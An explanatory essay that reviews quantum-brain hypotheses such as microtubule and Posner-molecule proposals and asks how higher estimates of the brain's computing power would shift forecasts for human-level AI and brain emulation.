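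Ma and Wang describe a 2023 experiment in which Kalra and colleagues tracked absorbed energy as it moved through microtubules. The energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres, less than the length of one tubulin, and lasted about 10^-8 seconds. That distance is hard to explain with the standard theory, in which energy hops from molecule to molecule. Two anaesthetics shortened the distance. But the 10^-8 seconds does not show how long any superposition lasted, because a molecule can hold energy long after its superposition with its neighbours has gone. This too is evidence about how energy moves, and it does not show that microtubules compute anything.

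### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the effect. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight male rats. The researchers gave the rats the anaesthetic gas isoflurane in repeated sessions and timed how long each took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that binds to microtubules, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. Seven of the eight took longer, and the people timing them did not know which injections contained the drug.

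All the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues also tested four rats that never received epothilone B, and those rats slowed down by 69 seconds too, over about 70 days of sessions. The researchers argue that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the main result. Before the drug, the eight rats had slowed by an average of 2.5 seconds a day between paired sessions two days apart, which would add up to 40 seconds over 16 days. But when the researchers left out eight outlying times, the estimated effect was only 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might account for most or all of it. A study with parallel groups of treated and untreated rats would settle this.

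Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study broadly replicated the effect in mice, using different drugs that act on microtubules. But isoflurane has other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that the gas activates a protein that releases calcium inside cells, and that mice bred with a version of the protein that isoflurane does not activate were more resistant to the anaesthetic.

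Even a perfect replication in rats would not be evidence of quantum computation or any other quantum effect. Microtubules carry supplies to synapses, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an anaesthetic might reduce neural activity by interfering with that transport. They favour the quantum explanation because it predicted a role for microtubules, whereas most other theories of consciousness make no prediction about them.

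### Fisher's nuclear spins

In 2015, the physicist Matthew Fisher made a proposal that avoids the worst of the coherence problem by relying on the nuclei of phosphorus atoms instead of proteins or moving charges. Each nucleus has a spin, a quantum property that makes it act like a tiny magnet with two states. Nuclear spins interact only weakly with their surroundings, and some early quantum computers used them at room temperature.

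In the proposal, as Ma and Wang explain it, six phosphorus atoms sit inside a cluster of calcium and phosphate called a Posner molecule, which might protect their spins for seconds or even minutes. Chemical reactions could entangle the spins of different Posner molecules, and different neurons could then take up those molecules. When the molecules bind and break apart, they would release calcium in a coordinated way, causing the neurons to release their signalling chemicals together.

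Unlike superradiance, entangled phosphorus spins in Posner molecules would give the brain a way to store and use quantum information. They could also make emulation extremely hard. Just 50 Posner molecules contain 300 phosphorus nuclei, and if their spins were all strongly entangled, a full description would need about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes.

But nobody has observed entangled spins in Posner molecules, inside or outside a brain. Later calculations suggest the molecules are less symmetrical than Fisher assumed and would lose coherence much sooner. In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested a related prediction in anaesthetised mice. Lowering the calcium in the mice's brains deepened the anaesthesia. Adding calcium back reversed the effect, and calcium-43, whose nucleus has spin, worked as well as calcium-40, whose nucleus has none. If nuclear spin mattered, the two should have differed. This counts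 against the proposal, though less directly than a test on phosphorus would.

In some other experiments, two isotopes of lithium did have different effects in an animal model of mania, and xenon was a weaker anaesthetic in mice when its nuclei had spin. However, spins can also change the rate of certain chemical reactions between molecules with unpaired electrons. That would be a quantum effect, but a brain model could represent it by changing a reaction rate. The results therefore do not show that spins carry out computations, and Ma and Wang conclude that the results do not specifically support Posner molecules.

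Ma and Wang also review a claim of entanglement across the whole brain. In 2022, Kerskens and López Pérez used an MRI method that should suppress ordinary signals, and detected a signal that followed the heartbeat in awake people. They inferred that some process in the brain was entangling the spins of hydrogen nuclei. A critic replied that pulsing blood and ordinary magnetic interactions could produce the same signal, and no independent group has published a replication. Even if the signal does come from entanglement, that would not show that the brain uses entanglement to compute.

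### Chance and copying

Quantum physics could limit the copying of a person even if the brain performs no quantum computation. The rule against copying an unknown qubit applies to any unknown quantum state, including that of a brain. Aaronson treats it as an open question whether a person's identity depends on details that this rule makes impossible to copy. The details would not need to stay coherent for long, because the brain might amplify small chance events, such as the opening of one ion channel, into different decisions.

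A quantum computer would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is reading the brain's state, not calculating what happens next. An ordinary program could instead draw random numbers with the right probabilities. It would then act in ways the person might have, which is all that Sandberg and Bostrom ask of an emulation, but it could not predict what the person would actually do.

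## What a higher figure would do to AI forecasts

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in order to forecast when machines would match people. Each extrapolated the falling price of computing to the date when a machine as fast as a brain would be affordable. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than they thought, the price has to fall for longer before such a machine is affordable.

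Moravec's date for machines that match the brain depended on who would pay for them. He later recalled thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach his early figure of 10^12 operations per second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. No such project followed, and by the mid-1980s he was predicting a $10,000 computer capable of 10^13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he expected machines costing about $1,000 to match the brain in the 2020s, at his new figure of 10^14. He chose that price because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only if they cost less than humans. He expected supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do.

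Kurzweil gave separate dates for hardware and software. In 2005 he told Forbes that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. In an essay for Scientific American, he predicted that programmers would largely master the software for intelligence by 2029, when an average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains. He still gave 2029 for human-level AI in his 2024 book.

### What $1,000 buys

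Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. This unit multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. For 16-bit arithmetic, $1,000 therefore bought

1,000 × 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 × 10^13 operations per second.

Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If it grew as fast in 2026, $1,000 now buys about 1.3 × 10^14.

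Moravec's forecast of 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s was therefore about right, though the comparison makes his forecast look more accurate than it was because it uses the chips' peak speeds and leaves out the rest of the computer. AI chips also aren't sold in $1,000 portions; an Nvidia H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. On the other hand, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in today's money.

At the current rate of improvement, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2037, some 17 years later than Kurzweil predicted. But he later said that his best estimate was 10^14 and that he had raised it to 10^16 as a safety margin. For 10^14, his prediction was off by only about six years.

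### How long each factor of ten takes

If the computing a dollar buys doubles every T years, getting R times as much takes T × log₂ R years. One order of magnitude is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings, so if the brain figure rises by k orders of magnitude, the date moves back by

delay ≈ 3.3 × k × T years.

The table applies this to three higher figures, starting from Kurzweil's 10^16. The middle doubling time is Epoch AI's current estimate.

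| Higher figure | Orders of magnitude above 10^16 | Delay if T = 1 year | If T = 1.7 years | If T = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 10^19 for copying a person | 3 | 10 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| Dettmers's 10^21 | 5 | 17 years | 28 years | 33 years |
| Hameroff's 10^27 | 11 | 37 years | 62 years | 73 years |

The doubling time matters as much as the brain figure. Moravec reported that it was two years after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and he saw hints that it would shrink further. A supercomputer of 1998 cost about $20 million and ran at perhaps 3 million MIPS, or 150 MIPS for every $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 takes about 19 doublings, which would happen by 2017, 2027 or 2037 depending on which of his three rates is used. Epoch AI puts the present doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years, so a forecast that assumes one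 year now looks too optimistic.

Sandberg and Bostrom's dates, listed by AI Impacts, show the same effect. For a $1 million machine built from ordinary commercial computers, they expected 10^18 FLOP/s in 2042, 10^22 in 2068 and 10^25 in 2087, or about two years per doubling. On the faster trend for supercomputers, the dates were 2019, 2033 and 2044. At Epoch AI's prices and rate of growth, $1 million of chips will reach a peak of 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2032, between the two forecasts for that speed.

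All these delays assume that the trend continues, but it probably can't last through the hundred-billion-fold improvement that Hameroff's figure requires. Even if each operation erased only eight bits, the Landauer limit means that an ordinary computer performing 10^27 operations per second at room temperature would use at least 23 megawatts. That is too much power for a personal computer, however cheap chips become. A personal computer that fast would need reversible hardware, which erases almost no information, and we can't predict from past chip prices when that might arrive.

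The formula also assumes a fixed budget, but a buyer who spends more can have the computing sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies spend more. At that pace, it grows a thousandfold in a little over four years. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each chip performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^21 per second, already more than Dettmers's estimate for a brain. Spending can't grow this fast for decades, but a very expensive machine with enough computing may arrive long before a $1,000 one.

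### When the delay applies

A higher figure would raise the computing needed for a brain emulation by the full amount, because an emulation has to run at whatever level of detail is necessary. A higher figure would delay AI in general only if AI has to copy how the brain works, or if every other method needs just as much computing.

Moravec predicted programs that do the brain's job by any efficient method, so finding more activity inside neurons would not by itself change his forecast.

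Kurzweil's forecast is more vulnerable to a higher figure. As AI Impacts reconstructs his 2005 argument, hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. He expected this work to keep pace with hardware because brain scans were improving exponentially and researchers quickly turned the data into working models. If useful models of brain regions needed far more detail than he thought, his route to AI would take longer. But engineers built today's language models by training large networks on text, with little help from brain scans.

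### What today's AI needs to run

The best-documented large model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or word fragment). At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 10^11 operations. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, it needs

10^11 × 100 = 10^13 operations per second.

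That is a tenth of Moravec's figure, a thousandth of Kurzweil's, and a hundredth of the 10^15 that Carlsmith, in his report for Open Philanthropy, thought was probably enough. The model's figure leaves out the computing needed to process earlier text, which grows with the length of the document. DeepSeek's developers judged that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best models of the time.

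The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models. Epoch AI once guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, had around 400 billion parameters and generated about 60 tokens a second. If it used every parameter for every token, it needed about 5 × 10^13 operations per second. Today's best models may well be larger. A model with a trillion active parameters that generates 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10^14 operations per second.

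Whatever today's AI models can do takes far less than 10^21 operations per second, and we can tell this without knowing a model's size. If a single running copy needed 10^21, it would take up two thirds of the Colossus 2 data centre, and a company could not serve millions of people at once. At 10^27, one copy would need more than 600,000 data centres of that size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in 2026, reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, at about 40 minutes per task.

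Long, loosely defined projects are still much harder for them:

- Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a November report in which six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, tried real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee.
- In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best system managed 2.5% when the test first came out.
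- The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on simulated office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of scattered files. Fable 5 did best, and met every requirement on 3% of tasks.

The results give no evidence that too little computing caused these failures, although a defender of higher brain figures could argue that it did, and may be right. A model that learns nothing from one job to the next might fail in the same way however fast it ran. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came partly from better software for using the models. Still, as long as the failures remain, present AI is only weak evidence that 10^13 or 10^14 is enough for all human work.

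### Training is a separate cost

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took far more computing than running it. The usual rule is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. With 33 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 operations.

Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

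Hameroff's 10^27 is for a single second, whereas Grok 4's similar total is for the whole of training, so the two are not comparable. A fairer comparison is between training and a lifetime of brain activity. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performed 10^16 operations per second would perform 10^25 by the age of 30, the same as DeepSeek's training run. With Carlsmith's 10^15, it would perform 10^24.

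Moravec expected this division of labour in 1998, when he imagined large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. The division also weakens his argument that nobody would use an expensive machine to produce one artificial human, since millions of people can share the result of one training run. The date of the first human-level AI therefore depends more on when someone can afford to train the model than on when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing.

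### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around the cost of training. Her "biological anchors" were several guesses at how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, each based on something in biology. The central ones started from the brain. Cotra assumed that the AI would need about as much computing to run as a brain does, give or take, and then estimated what it would cost to train a network of that size:

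training cost = operations per second to run the model × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples.

The middle term was very uncertain, because a model might learn from examples that each last a second, or it might have to act for weeks or years before finding out whether it had done well. Cotra tried a range of such horizons, averaged the results with the other anchors, and estimated when companies could afford the computing. Her central date was in the 2050s.

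That date now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, attributes this mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, or how fast better methods get more out of each operation. She assumed about 30% a year, and the real rate was about 200%. She had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Computing also grew faster than she expected, so "effective" computing, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In 2022, Cotra moved her date to 2040. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, the model gave 2030.

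A higher brain figure would delay AI forecasts less than it would delay the $1,000 computer. If the figure were three orders of magnitude higher, training would take at least a thousand times more computing. That would add about five and a half years at Cotra's rate of growth, or about three at the actual rate, compared with 17 for the $1,000 computer. The delay would be somewhat longer if larger networks also need more examples. Eleven orders of magnitude would add about 11 years at the actual rate, but it is doubtful that growth that fast could last so long, because much of it comes from rising budgets.

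The brain figure could have been too low even though the 2050s forecast was too late, because a larger error elsewhere could have pushed the forecast later. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors entirely and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has clearly appeared, but he was right that the 2050s were too late. The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast.

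### What holds emulation back

Progress in language models does little to advance brain emulation, which needs measurements of a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in 2025 that brain models are severely short of data. They reported that nobody had yet recorded at least 95% of an animal's neurons, across 95% of its brain, in enough detail to distinguish single spikes. Researchers also rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain.

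A rough comparison of costs supports this view. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron's connections at about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The same group estimates that a human-scale simulation would need 10^19 FLOP/s, which would cost about $110 million in chips at Epoch AI's prices. Brain simulations use only a percent or two of a machine's peak speed, so $11 billion is more realistic, still less than a hundredth of the cost of the map.

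Computing would become the larger obstacle if an emulation had to track the chemistry inside neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10^25 FLOP/s, and the chips to supply it would cost over $100 trillion even if they ran at peak speed.

The delay from a higher figure would also overlap with the wait for data. Suppose it takes 30 years to collect the data needed to emulate a human brain. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, a dollar will by then buy about 200,000 times as much computing as it does now. A brain figure three or even five orders of magnitude higher than expected might then cause little or no delay, while one eleven orders higher would still delay emulation by decades.
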